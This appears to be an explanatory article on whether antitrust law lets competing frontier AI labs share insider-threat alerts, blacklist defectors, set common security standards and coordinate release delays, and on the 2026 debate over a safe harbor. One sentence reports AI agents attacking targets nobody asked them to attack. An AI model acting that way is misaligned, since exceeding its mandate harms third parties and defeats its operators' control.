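# Antitrust limits on competing AI labs jointly enforcing safety and security rules

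## What antitrust law forbids and what the labs might agree to do

Antitrust law protects competition between firms. In the United States, its main rule against collusion is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Price-fixing cartels are the classic target, but an agreement made with good intentions can also violate it. The section applies to almost every industry, and so to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

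These labs compete for customers, investors and a small pool of researchers. All of them have models worth stealing and employees well placed to steal them. This is part of what security staff call insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks, sabotages or misuses a lab's models or secrets. Labs could work together to reduce that risk by warning each other about dangerous insiders, refusing to hire people who had betrayed a lab, and holding one another to a shared security standard. These are all agreements among competitors, and lawyers disagree about whether existing law allows them or Congress would have to change it. The European Union has a parallel ban in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, with its own route to exemption.

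### Why labs might want joint rules

Suppose a lab catches an engineer copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a personal drive. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The lab dismisses the engineer but doesn't disclose why, to avoid embarrassment or a defamation claim. Six months later, a rival hires the engineer and grants access to its own weights. Even a careful rival could do this, because it would have no way of knowing about the copying. Competition for staff is also fierce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired one AI specialist away from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million.

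The other difficulty is that vetting staff, splitting up access and locking down weights cost money and slow researchers down. A lab recovers some of that money by keeping its secrets. But if a thief used a stolen model for cyberattacks, most of the victims would be people outside the lab, so the lab has less reason to pay for protection than the public would like. A competitor that skips these measures can also release its next model sooner. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, treats the wider race on safety as a collective action problem, in which every lab would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. In a shorter essay, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead quotes a researcher who left OpenAI and warned that even a responsible lab faces others who can "cut corners to catch up". Felstead is writing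 mainly about safety research, not personnel security, but the incentive is much the same.

Labs already cooperate a little. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety evaluations on the other's public models. As far as their public terms show, neither project includes a penalty for a person who steals or a lab that allows the theft.

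### The example pact

An invented contract makes the legal questions concrete. Three leading labs, A, B and C, sign an agreement with four clauses.

- Clause 1, the alerts: each lab tells the other two about insider incidents, and sometimes names the person involved.
- Clause 2, the hiring ban: the labs keep a shared list of defectors, meaning insiders who have broken a lab's security rules or carried its secrets elsewhere. None of the three will hire anyone on the list for five years.
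- Clause 3, the common standard: all three labs must meet one security standard. A lab that fails it loses the alerts and loses access to a testing facility that the three share.
- Clause 4, the hold-back: when a lab fails a security check, all three hold back new models until that lab has repaired the fault.

A plaintiff's lawyer could fit each of these measures into a known antitrust category. The alerts are an information exchange, the sharing of business facts among competitors, which can be illegal by itself or serve as evidence of a wider agreement. The hiring ban looks like both a group boycott (an agreement among competitors not to deal with a person or firm) and a no-poach agreement (an agreement among employers not to recruit or hire one another's workers). Cutting off a lab that fails the standard is a group boycott of a firm. The hold-back is an output restriction, an agreement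 among competitors to make, develop or release less than they otherwise would.

These names matter because courts have a separate line of cases for each, and some of those lines are much harsher than others. The bare contract also leaves open many details that matter, including who adds people to the list, whether a listed person can contest it, whether a fourth lab may join, and who runs the security check.

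### Proving that there is an agreement

Section 1 covers "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains interstate or foreign trade. A plaintiff therefore has to show that separate parties made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably. The agreement is easy to prove in the example pact because the three labs signed it.

An agreement is harder to identify when nobody has signed anything. In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. William Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court asked whether the conduct came "from independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express". Telephone and internet subscribers had sued the regional phone companies that emerged from the break-up of AT&T. The subscribers pointed out that the companies all resisted new entrants in similar ways and all stayed out of one another's territories. They also quoted the chief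 executive of one company, Qwest, who had said that competing in another company's territory might bring in "a quick dollar" but would not be right.

The Court held that the complaint should be dismissed. It reasoned that parallel conduct is consistent with conspiracy, but equally consistent with firms independently reaching the same conclusion about the same market. Even "conscious parallelism", where a few large firms knowingly match one another, is lawful by itself. A complaint needs enough facts, taken as true, to suggest that the firms agreed. The standard is higher later in the case. To reach a trial, and to win one, the plaintiff needs evidence that tends to rule out independent action.

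"Plus factors" are the extra facts that can turn parallel conduct into evidence of agreement. Typical ones are private meetings just before the firms change their conduct, or conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy among eight film distributors without proof that they had spoken to each other. A cinema manager had sent all eight the same letter, which named every recipient and asked each to impose certain terms on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Court upheld the finding because each distributor knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan depended on all of them.

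Public statements by AI executives fall somewhere between those two cases. If one lab's chief announces a policy and others praise it, each may simply be giving an opinion. "We will do this if our competitors do" reads much more like an offer, and a rival's public agreement reads like an acceptance. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a proposed consumer class action in which the plaintiffs rely largely on statements the companies' leaders made on a single day.

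Even a weak complaint is expensive once it survives a motion to dismiss, because the parties then enter discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court cited a judicial memorandum that put discovery at up to 90 percent of litigation costs when the parties use it actively. The Court warned that this expense pushes defendants to settle claims they would probably win.

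### When a restraint is unreasonable

Courts have long read section 1 to ban only "undue" restraints, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018). Every contract restrains somebody, so a literal reading would outlaw most commerce. Courts have two main ways of deciding which restraints are undue.

Under the per se rule, some kinds of agreement are illegal regardless of their effects or the reasons for them. A plaintiff wins by proving that the agreement exists and is one of those kinds. Courts reserve the rule for restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". Price fixing, market division and output restrictions usually qualify, and so do some group boycotts. Felstead notes that judges hesitate to apply the rule when they have little experience with the type of arrangement, or when the product could not exist unless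 competitors agreed on something. Sports leagues are the standard example of the second situation, since teams cannot play each other without common rules.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, the test that weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. *American Express* sets out the procedure in three steps:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint substantially harms competition in a relevant market.
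2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive rationale, meaning some way in which the restraint makes the market work better.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

If the plaintiff fails at step 3, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, adds a final step in which the court weighs the harms against the benefits. It confirmed this in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023). This version of the test is likely to apply to labs headquartered in San Francisco.

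College sports provide a good example because the people harmed were workers rather than customers. In *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court reviewed rules by which American universities capped what they gave student athletes. At step 1, the trial judge found that the association had near-total control of the market for top college players' services and used it to hold down their compensation, which the association hardly disputed. At step 2, the association argued that the caps gave consumers more choice because fans value amateur sport as distinct from professional sport. The judge was sceptical, because the association could not define amateurism coherently and its only economic expert on consumer demand had interviewed people its lawyers picked. Still, the judge accepted that a ban on unlimited payments unrelated to education might help preserve demand.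 At step 3, the judge struck down the caps on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships, because they were far stricter than that purpose needed, and left the other caps standing. The Supreme Court unanimously affirmed.

Under *Alston*, judges can strike down some rules in an agreement and uphold others, so one unlawful clause would not necessarily invalidate the whole of any agreement among AI labs. The labs would also have to show at step 2 that their rules benefit competition. The association could not defend its caps just by saying that amateurism was admirable, so it tied them to what consumers wanted to watch.

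Courts also use an abbreviated form of the rule of reason, called the "quick look", which falls between the two tests. If anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that an arrangement would hurt customers, the court skips the detailed market analysis and asks the defendants to justify the arrangement at once. Leslie (2022), in *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval*, argues that *Alston* also gave defendants a new advantage, because the opinion lets a court clear a restraint after an equally brief inspection. Leslie considers such quick approval a mistake, but if this reading of *Alston* is right, a lawsuit over a pact with obviously trivial effects on competition could end early.

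### Why market share matters

Plaintiffs can prove harm at step 1 directly, by showing that output fell, prices rose or quality dropped. If they cannot, *American Express* allows indirect proof: market power, plus some evidence that the restraint harms competition. Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing too much business, and courts usually start with market share when assessing it. A foolish agreement among three small firms will mostly hurt the firms themselves, since customers and workers can go elsewhere. Those customers and workers may have no alternative if the market's leaders make the agreement.

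*American Express* concerned terms that a card network imposed on merchants, and the Court insisted on a carefully defined market in that setting. It said in a footnote that agreements between competitors are different. Earlier decisions had condemned some of them without a precise market definition, because a promise not to compete is suspect on its face. So a modest market share helps labs that make agreements with each other less than it would help a firm dealing with its suppliers, and it does not help at all under the per se rule.

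The outcome also depends on which market the court picks. Three leading labs might make most of the sales of the most capable general-purpose models but only a small share of all business software sales. For the hiring ban in the example pact, the relevant market would be a labour market. The three labs' share of it would be very small if the court counted all software engineers, but might be large if it counted only people who have trained frontier models.

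### Restraints that serve a joint project

Competitors may lawfully do many things together, such as running a laboratory or building a shared facility, and a joint project often needs some limits on its members. An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint activity, so courts judge it under the rule of reason. The idea goes back to an 1898 opinion by William Howard Taft, then a federal appeals judge. Someone who sells a bakery can promise not to open another one across the street, because otherwise no buyer would pay for the bakery's customers. Two rival bakers who agree to stay off each other's streets lack that justification, because their agreement isn't part of a sale.

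The leading modern case is the D.C. Circuit's *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines* (1986). Atlas, a national moving company, worked through local agents, some of which also took interstate jobs for themselves while using Atlas's name and equipment. Atlas told them to stop or leave the network. Judge Robert Bork, writing for the court, upheld the policy because it kept agents from free-riding on the joint business and because Atlas had only about 6 percent of the market, too little to hurt consumers by restricting supply.

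*The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine After Dagher* explains that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the doctrine applies to restrictions that a joint venture places on its members' activities outside the venture. It does not apply to the venture's own core business, such as the price of the product it sells. An ancillary restraint avoids the per se rule, but a court can still find it illegal under the rule of reason.

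For the three labs, the legitimate project would most likely be the shared testing facility and perhaps the alert system. They would then have to connect each restriction to that project. A rule about who may use the facility, and on what conditions, is directly related. If a rule is less directly related, such as one about whom Lab B may employ in an unrelated team, the labs would need evidence that the project could not work well without that rule.

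### Who can sue, and what they can win

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a case over the same agreement, and none of them has to wait for the others.

| Plaintiff | Legal basis | What the plaintiff can seek |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Sherman Act | Injunctions; fines and prison in criminal cases; treble damages when the government itself is the injured buyer |
| Federal Trade Commission | Section 5 of its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition" | Orders to stop the conduct, but no criminal penalties or treble damages |
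| State attorneys general | Federal antitrust law on behalf of residents; state antitrust statutes | Injunctions; treble damages for consumers in the state |
| Private plaintiffs | Clayton Act of 1914 | Injunctions; treble damages and legal fees |

The Sherman Act sets criminal penalties of up to $100 million for a corporation, and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Another federal law allows a larger fine, up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. The Justice Department has long brought section 1 prosecutions only for conduct that falls under the per se rule, which gives the executives who would sign a pact one more reason to care which test applies.

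Most antitrust suits are private. A private plaintiff must have suffered an injury caused by reduced competition, which is the type of injury antitrust law exists to prevent. Under the example pact, the obvious potential plaintiffs are an engineer who cannot find work because of the list, a lab that loses access to the testing facility, and subscribers who waited longer for a better model. Subscribers can sue as a class, which combines losses of a few dollars each into one large claim.

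A successful plaintiff collects treble damages, three times the loss it proves. Each member of an illegal agreement is liable for the whole sum, and in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) the Supreme Court held that a defendant who pays has no right to contribution, so it cannot make the others reimburse it. If a court puts subscribers' losses from the pact at $50 million, trebling makes that $150 million. If Lab A has already settled for $10 million and Lab B for $20 million, the court subtracts those payments after trebling, and Lab C owes the remaining $120 million alone. Every defendant is therefore under pressure to settle before the rest do, even one with a good case. Some statutes reduce this pressure by limiting certain joint ventures' liability to actual damages, as Felstead points out.

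### What labs may do alone, and what they may ask for together

Section 1 does not cover decisions a lab makes by itself. Lab A can adopt the strictest security standard in the industry, turn away every applicant it distrusts, and hold a model back for a year. It can publish these decisions and hope other labs follow. (A firm with monopoly power also has to consider section 2 of the Act, which covers monopolisation and applies even without an agreement.) The subscribers in the 2026 class action do not object to any company slowing its own work for the sake of safety, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

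A unilateral promise can be hard to distinguish from an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead observes that a promise merely to stop competing might count as unilateral. But the other lab would presumably have to accept any assistance, and its acceptance would create an agreement that a court could examine. OpenAI also says in the charter that it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements".

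Labs may also petition the government jointly under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court decisions. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a joint publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. In *Pennington* (1965), large coal companies and a union had lobbied the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that small mines could not afford. The Court held in both cases that a joint effort to influence public officials does not violate the Sherman Act, even if its purpose is to eliminate competitors. The Court reasoned in part that Congress had aimed the Act at business conduct, not politics, and that the Constitution protects the right to petition.

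The protection fails when the petition is a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit that a firm files only to burden a rival with legal costs. It also does not cover a boycott used as leverage. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C. refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They sought legislation and got it, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se. The three labs could therefore jointly ask Congress for a law that imposes every clause of their pact, including the hold-back. If they stopped releasing models in the meantime to pressure Congress, they would need some other defence.

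## The view that labs need a statutory safe harbor

Labs may lobby Congress together, and some have begun to ask it for protection from antitrust law. These labs and several AI policy lawyers want a safe harbor, a rule that removes or reduces antitrust liability for defined conduct that meets set conditions.

Felstead has made the case for a statutory safe harbor at greatest length. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security in August 2026, makes a second version of it. Its writers had developed a legislative proposal the year before through the Law Reform Institute. Both Felstead and the Just Security paper object that nobody can tell in advance which safety cooperation is legal. Felstead accepts that most of it might survive a lawsuit, and the paper presumes that labs are already allowed to share some information.

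### The argument for legislation

The argument starts with a collective action problem, which is that a lab that takes precautions alone falls behind. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technological catastrophe, called on all labs to pause the training of new models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic has since written similarly, in an essay that Felstead discusses, that if it stopped alone, a different company would become the front-runner.

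The Institute's writers apply this reasoning to copying by foreign developers. Chinese labs have used distillation, training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, to reproduce the abilities of American models. An American lab can delay this by releasing a new model only to trusted partners at first, but if a competitor offers a comparable model to everyone, the copiers will use that one. Weak internal security creates a similar problem, because a thief who wants frontier weights can steal them from the least protected lab.

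An effective pact has to bind its members, which creates the legal difficulty. Anthropic's essay listed what a credible pause would need: several well-funded labs stopping under the same conditions, a way for each to verify that the others have stopped, and rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would look for much the same things, because commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection also "establish the existence and terms" of an agreement among competitors.

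The example pact has all four features. The labs commit themselves in writing, alert one another to incidents, submit to a security check and cut off a lab that fails it. If they dropped all this and each lab independently announced that it took security seriously, *Twombly* would probably protect them, but a careless lab would lose nothing by ignoring its own announcement. A judge might find a verified pact with narrow triggers more reasonable than a vague one, but labs that have signed it can't end the case early by denying that they agreed to anything.

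Felstead describes a lab's general counsel weighing that risk by asking whether the company wants years of litigation, with treble damages and follow-on class actions, even if it might win in the end. A lawyer who permits the wrong call between two security researchers may help to create a conspiracy claim, while the small loss from forbidding a harmless call will mostly go unmeasured.

The Institute's writers say delay makes this worse. Whether a contact is legal depends heavily on its facts, so each one needs a legal review, which a busy researcher may not bother to request. They quote a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would allow little contact between ordinary employees of different labs without "some sort of guidance or safe harbor". Just Security's evidence that lawyers do behave this way is mainly off-the-record remarks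 by lab employees and testimony by the head of the Frontier Model Forum.

Federal agencies could offer some reassurance without a new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace their guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Felstead and the Institute's writers would welcome new guidelines. The Justice Department could also issue a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a firm's proposed conduct. But a business review often takes months, which is too slow for a security flaw that several labs need to fix within a week.

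A federal agency's statement of enforcement policy also covers only that agency's own enforcement. It does not prevent a subscriber, a blacklisted engineer or a state attorney general from suing. If a court orders Lab C to pay $120 million, a favorable letter from the agency does not reduce that amount. Congress can change what all of these plaintiffs are entitled to claim, including under state law if it writes that into the statute. This is the main reason supporters want legislation as well as guidance.

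The Institute's writers find a precedent in cybersecurity. In April 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". By their account, companies still had doubts, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts such sharing from the antitrust laws. Just Security concedes that the Act may not have changed much about what was legal. In this view, the Act helped because a lawyer could cite the statute instead of writing a memo about the rule of reason.

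### What supporters want Congress to do

Felstead would build on existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit their liability to actual damages. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't protect a joint pause. Felstead would amend it to cover output restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk, such as a halt after labs discover a dangerous new capability. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. For sharing information, Felstead proposes an exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law.

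The Law Reform Institute's writers have less faith in the research statute. A venture has to notify the government to get the Act's full protection, which they say will generally not suit quick, informal contact between researchers who have no contract. They support the Schiff-Banks bill, a bipartisan proposal of July 2026 that would protect both information sharing and coordinated delays. They disclose that the Institute gave the sponsors' offices input on the bill, so their article is partly advocacy for a text they helped to shape.

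Proponents argue that a safe harbor should protect agreements to delay releases. An executive order asks labs to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Several labs might be willing to allow more time, but a lab that did so alone would launch after its competitors. If the labs agreed to wait together, the agreement could look like an output restriction, so their lawyers might advise against it even though its purpose was to give the government more time.

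For pauses, Felstead prefers a legal mandate, which is not strictly a safe harbor. A statute would require labs to stop development when a model crossed a defined danger threshold, so each lab would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. Felstead calls this the cleanest answer but the least likely one in the near term. Felstead also rejects a "general dispensation" for AI companies, arguing that the industry is already concentrated and that a loose exemption could give cover to ordinary collusion.

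### Amodei's request for a waiver

In a 2024 submission to a federal agency, which Felstead quotes, Anthropic asked regulators only to "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination". By September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an antitrust waiver.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which made progress much faster. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that labs in democratic countries coordinate with one another, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

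Antitrust law matters most at the second step, where Amodei wanted the labs to agree on shared safety standards and limit how fast AI advances without checks. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the antitrust waiver would be narrow. It would let competitors hold safety conversations, which governments would have to permit but not join. Amodei also thought government mediation would help, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

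Three labs could discuss a speed limit under the waiver and still break section 1 by adopting it, unless the waiver covered agreements as well as conversations. A US waiver would also leave the labs exposed in Europe. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, Constantin notes, and its one soft safe harbor for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability.

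Amodei had taken another route in June, asking in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory third-party testing, a government power to block dangerous models, and strong security standards to protect model weights. Labs would not need an antitrust waiver to comply with any of these, because the law would bind each lab separately. A legal security standard could also replace part of clause 3 of the example pact.

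The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), moved back in that direction. In its revised second step, "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI". The essay outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pacing more generally. An antitrust waiver is not among them, and the emphasis had shifted from permission for the labs to obligations on them, which is close to what Felstead prefers. Labs would have less need for a waiver if Congress enacted the whole framework, but they might still want one to cover agreements that went beyond the legal minimum, or the months or years before a law passed.

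Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed a federal framework but said that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan reports. This is some evidence against the claim that legal fear stops labs from cooperating, although work among three companies' leaders does not show what a junior security engineer may do. AI companies later sought much more than a waiver for conversations. By October, they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

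Stan reports that the consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September cite Amodei's public request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead anyway as evidence of intent. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects a lab from liability for asking the government for an exemption, but these plaintiffs are suing over an alleged agreement to slow down and using the request to help prove it. A lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that even seeking clarity carries some risk.

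### Sharing information, slowing down and refusing to hire

Supporters often use the same argument to defend protection for information sharing and protection for slowdowns, but they are asking Congress for different things. For information sharing, they mostly want certainty about conduct that is probably lawful in many cases. The Institute for Law & AI's warning about contact between employees is about this kind of uncertainty, as are complaints that labs cannot share information about distillation. For slowdowns, supporters want permission for something that a court might condemn under the per se rule. Felstead and the Law Reform Institute's writers ask for both protections, with stricter conditions on slowdowns. The Law Reform Institute's writers, for example, support requiring labs to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay.

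None of these proposals includes permission to blacklist people. Felstead lists six forms of cooperation, none of which is about hiring: joint testing, incident sharing, exchange of safety methods, shared computing resources, pauses and standard-setting. Felstead is concerned with defection by a lab that breaks a pause, not by an employee who steals weights. Just Security discusses model theft at length, but the remedies it supports are information sharing, mutual assistance and delay. Amodei's second step concerns standards and the speed of progress.

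Such a law could therefore substantially protect clause 4 of the example pact, the hold-back, and the parts of clause 1 that deal with technical incidents. It might also cover an alert that names a person, if it defined security information broadly enough. The hiring ban in clause 2 would need a separate justification, because telling a competitor what an engineer did is different from agreeing that nobody will employ that engineer for five years.

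## The views that labs should get no exemption or only agency guidance

Many of the officials and antitrust specialists who responded publicly to Amodei's request for a waiver in September 2026 opposed it. Some reject any exemption because they distrust the companies asking for it and think competition makes those companies safer. Others think existing law already allows sensible safety cooperation, and that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could remove most of the remaining doubt by explaining how they would apply the law.

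### Barriers to entry

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, spoke at Georgetown University on 15 September 2026, the week after Amodei made the request. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic directly, and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy. Ferguson said he is alarmed when companies come to Washington "asking for a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption". He argued that they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that the added request for an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious".

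A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that makes it hard for new firms to enter a market. A regulation can be a barrier even if it applies equally to every firm. Suppose a licence to train frontier models costs $50 million a year in testing, audits and legal work. That would be 0.5% of revenue for a lab with annual revenue of $10 billion, but 50% for a start-up with $100 million.

Antitrust immunity makes a barrier to entry, such as a licensing rule, more valuable to the firms behind it. Companies that agree to slow down or raise prices usually have to worry that an outsider will do neither and take their customers. Their agreement can last if a licensing rule keeps outsiders from entering and an exemption blocks antitrust suits. A safety pause needs much the same conditions, because it does little for safety if outsiders can ignore it. But if no outsider can break the pause, customers have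 nowhere else to go.

Ferguson objects to the combination of regulation and immunity. His objection is therefore strongest against clauses 3 and 4 of the example pact, under which three leading labs would set a standard, cut off a lab that failed it and delay their products together. It is much weaker against a law that only lets labs warn each other about an attack, because such a law would not keep anyone out of the market unless the labs refused to warn their smaller rivals.

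In March, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council at the White House, said that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" whose models kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Baasch was urging enforcers to be wary of intervening, so we can't infer his view of an exemption from the remark, but an agreed slowdown would suspend the rivalry he praised. In April, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that he wanted America to be an AI giant without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

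The administration did not reject safety cooperation outright. A top US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But by October, Law360 reports, the administration was calling the AI companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging". A moat is business slang for an advantage that keeps competitors out, so this repeated Ferguson's complaint. These remarks don't commit an agency to sue over any particular agreement, but they suggest that a lab should not count on the administration to help get an exemption through Congress.

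### Competition and liability as safeguards

David Sacks, who heads President Trump's panel of science and technology advisers and led White House policy on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, thinks the labs can slow down without anyone's permission. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September post in which Sacks told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "to agree not to build it". He wrote that they should stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also wanted them to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability, because he thinks liability and market pressure already discipline them.

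Following this advice is safe under section 1 only if each company decides alone. Sacks also pointed out that these companies are themselves the frontier, which suggests they have nobody to catch up with, but each still has to worry about the other, and probably about at least three more labs if Baasch's count is right. In a market where the lead changes every week, a lab that pauses alone will quickly lose its place. The evidence of healthy competition is therefore also evidence of the collective action problem that supporters of a statute describe.

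Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who has run for office as a Democrat, reaches a similar conclusion about liability in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). AI companies have asked for antitrust immunity, for a federal agency to license large models, and for a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Teachout sees these requests as attempts to escape ordinary law. She would rely first on the threat of lawsuits. Investors avoid products that carry heavy liability, and a company selling shares to the public must disclose its material risks, so a firm that expected its product to cause a catastrophe should struggle to raise money. She cites as precedents carmakers, whose cars became safer under liability law, and drugmakers, who had to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

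Teachout argues that labs do not need to collude to share safety information, and that collusion would weaken liability. Collusion could weaken liability by changing what counts as reasonable care. A plaintiff claiming negligence has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and a competitor that took more care is very useful evidence. If all the leading labs have agreed on the same precautions, no such competitor exists. A court can still find that a whole industry was careless, but this is harder for a plaintiff to prove. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although radios were not yet standard on tugs.

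Europe also relies partly on liability. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person does not have to prove the maker was careless. Law360 reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, believes competition in AI mitigates risk. In an extract from her speech at a Fordham conference in New York on 17 September, published by the European Commission, she called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence" in keeping markets open, but added that it can come too late in digital markets, which therefore need rules in advance. She also said a key focus of enforcement was stopping big technology companies from using past dominance to gain an advantage in AI. An official with that priority would probably scrutinize a pact that let three leading labs decide who may use a shared testing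 facility.

Labs have commercial reasons to protect model weights that were expensive to train, but competition and liability still give them less reason to prevent insider theft than to prevent the unsafe products that Sacks and Teachout have in mind. A business customer may well leave a lab whose model leaks the customer's documents. It has less reason to leave a lab that guards its weights badly, since most victims of a stolen model would be strangers to the customer. Those victims could sue, but they would have to trace the attack to a particular stolen model and persuade a court to hold the lab responsible for someone else's crime. A large enough attack could also cause more damage than the lab could pay for.

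### Rules made by government

Someone who doubts that markets are enough can still oppose an exemption because they think public authorities should write the rules. One anonymous expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says major developers have already proven that they lack the right incentives, and wants regulators to set rules before harm occurs. The consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google told the court that they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules, according to Fortune.

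When a government agency writes the security rules, a plaintiff has no agreement between labs to challenge, and the labs no longer decide what the rules require. If the labs write their own standard, they can set it at a level that suits their existing systems but is expensive for a newcomer to meet. A regulator may do the same, especially after heavy lobbying, but outsiders can usually comment on a proposed rule and challenge the final version in court.

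Hanley and Rao (2026) oppose an exemption but would still let labs discuss safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, they call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They consider that structure more important than the exemption.

Opponents of an exemption disagree about how much regulation they want. Ferguson is suspicious of both the immunity and the rules that the labs are requesting, and Sacks rejects an approval process. Teachout wants new safety laws that add to existing law rather than replace it. She would also strengthen private lawsuits and keep state enforcement, so that an industry that captured one federal agency would still face other enforcers. Sacks might be satisfied if Congress passed neither an exemption nor a new safety law, but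 Teachout would not be.

### The case for guidance

On 17 November 2026, the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the answers of a panel of antitrust experts it had asked how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. The experts could say either that existing principles already distinguish narrow safety cooperation from a naked restraint, which is an agreement with no purpose except to limit competition, or that such agreements carry obvious legal risk, so firms need an exemption or guidance. Most resisted a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be welcome. Only one of the quoted answers left open an exemption.

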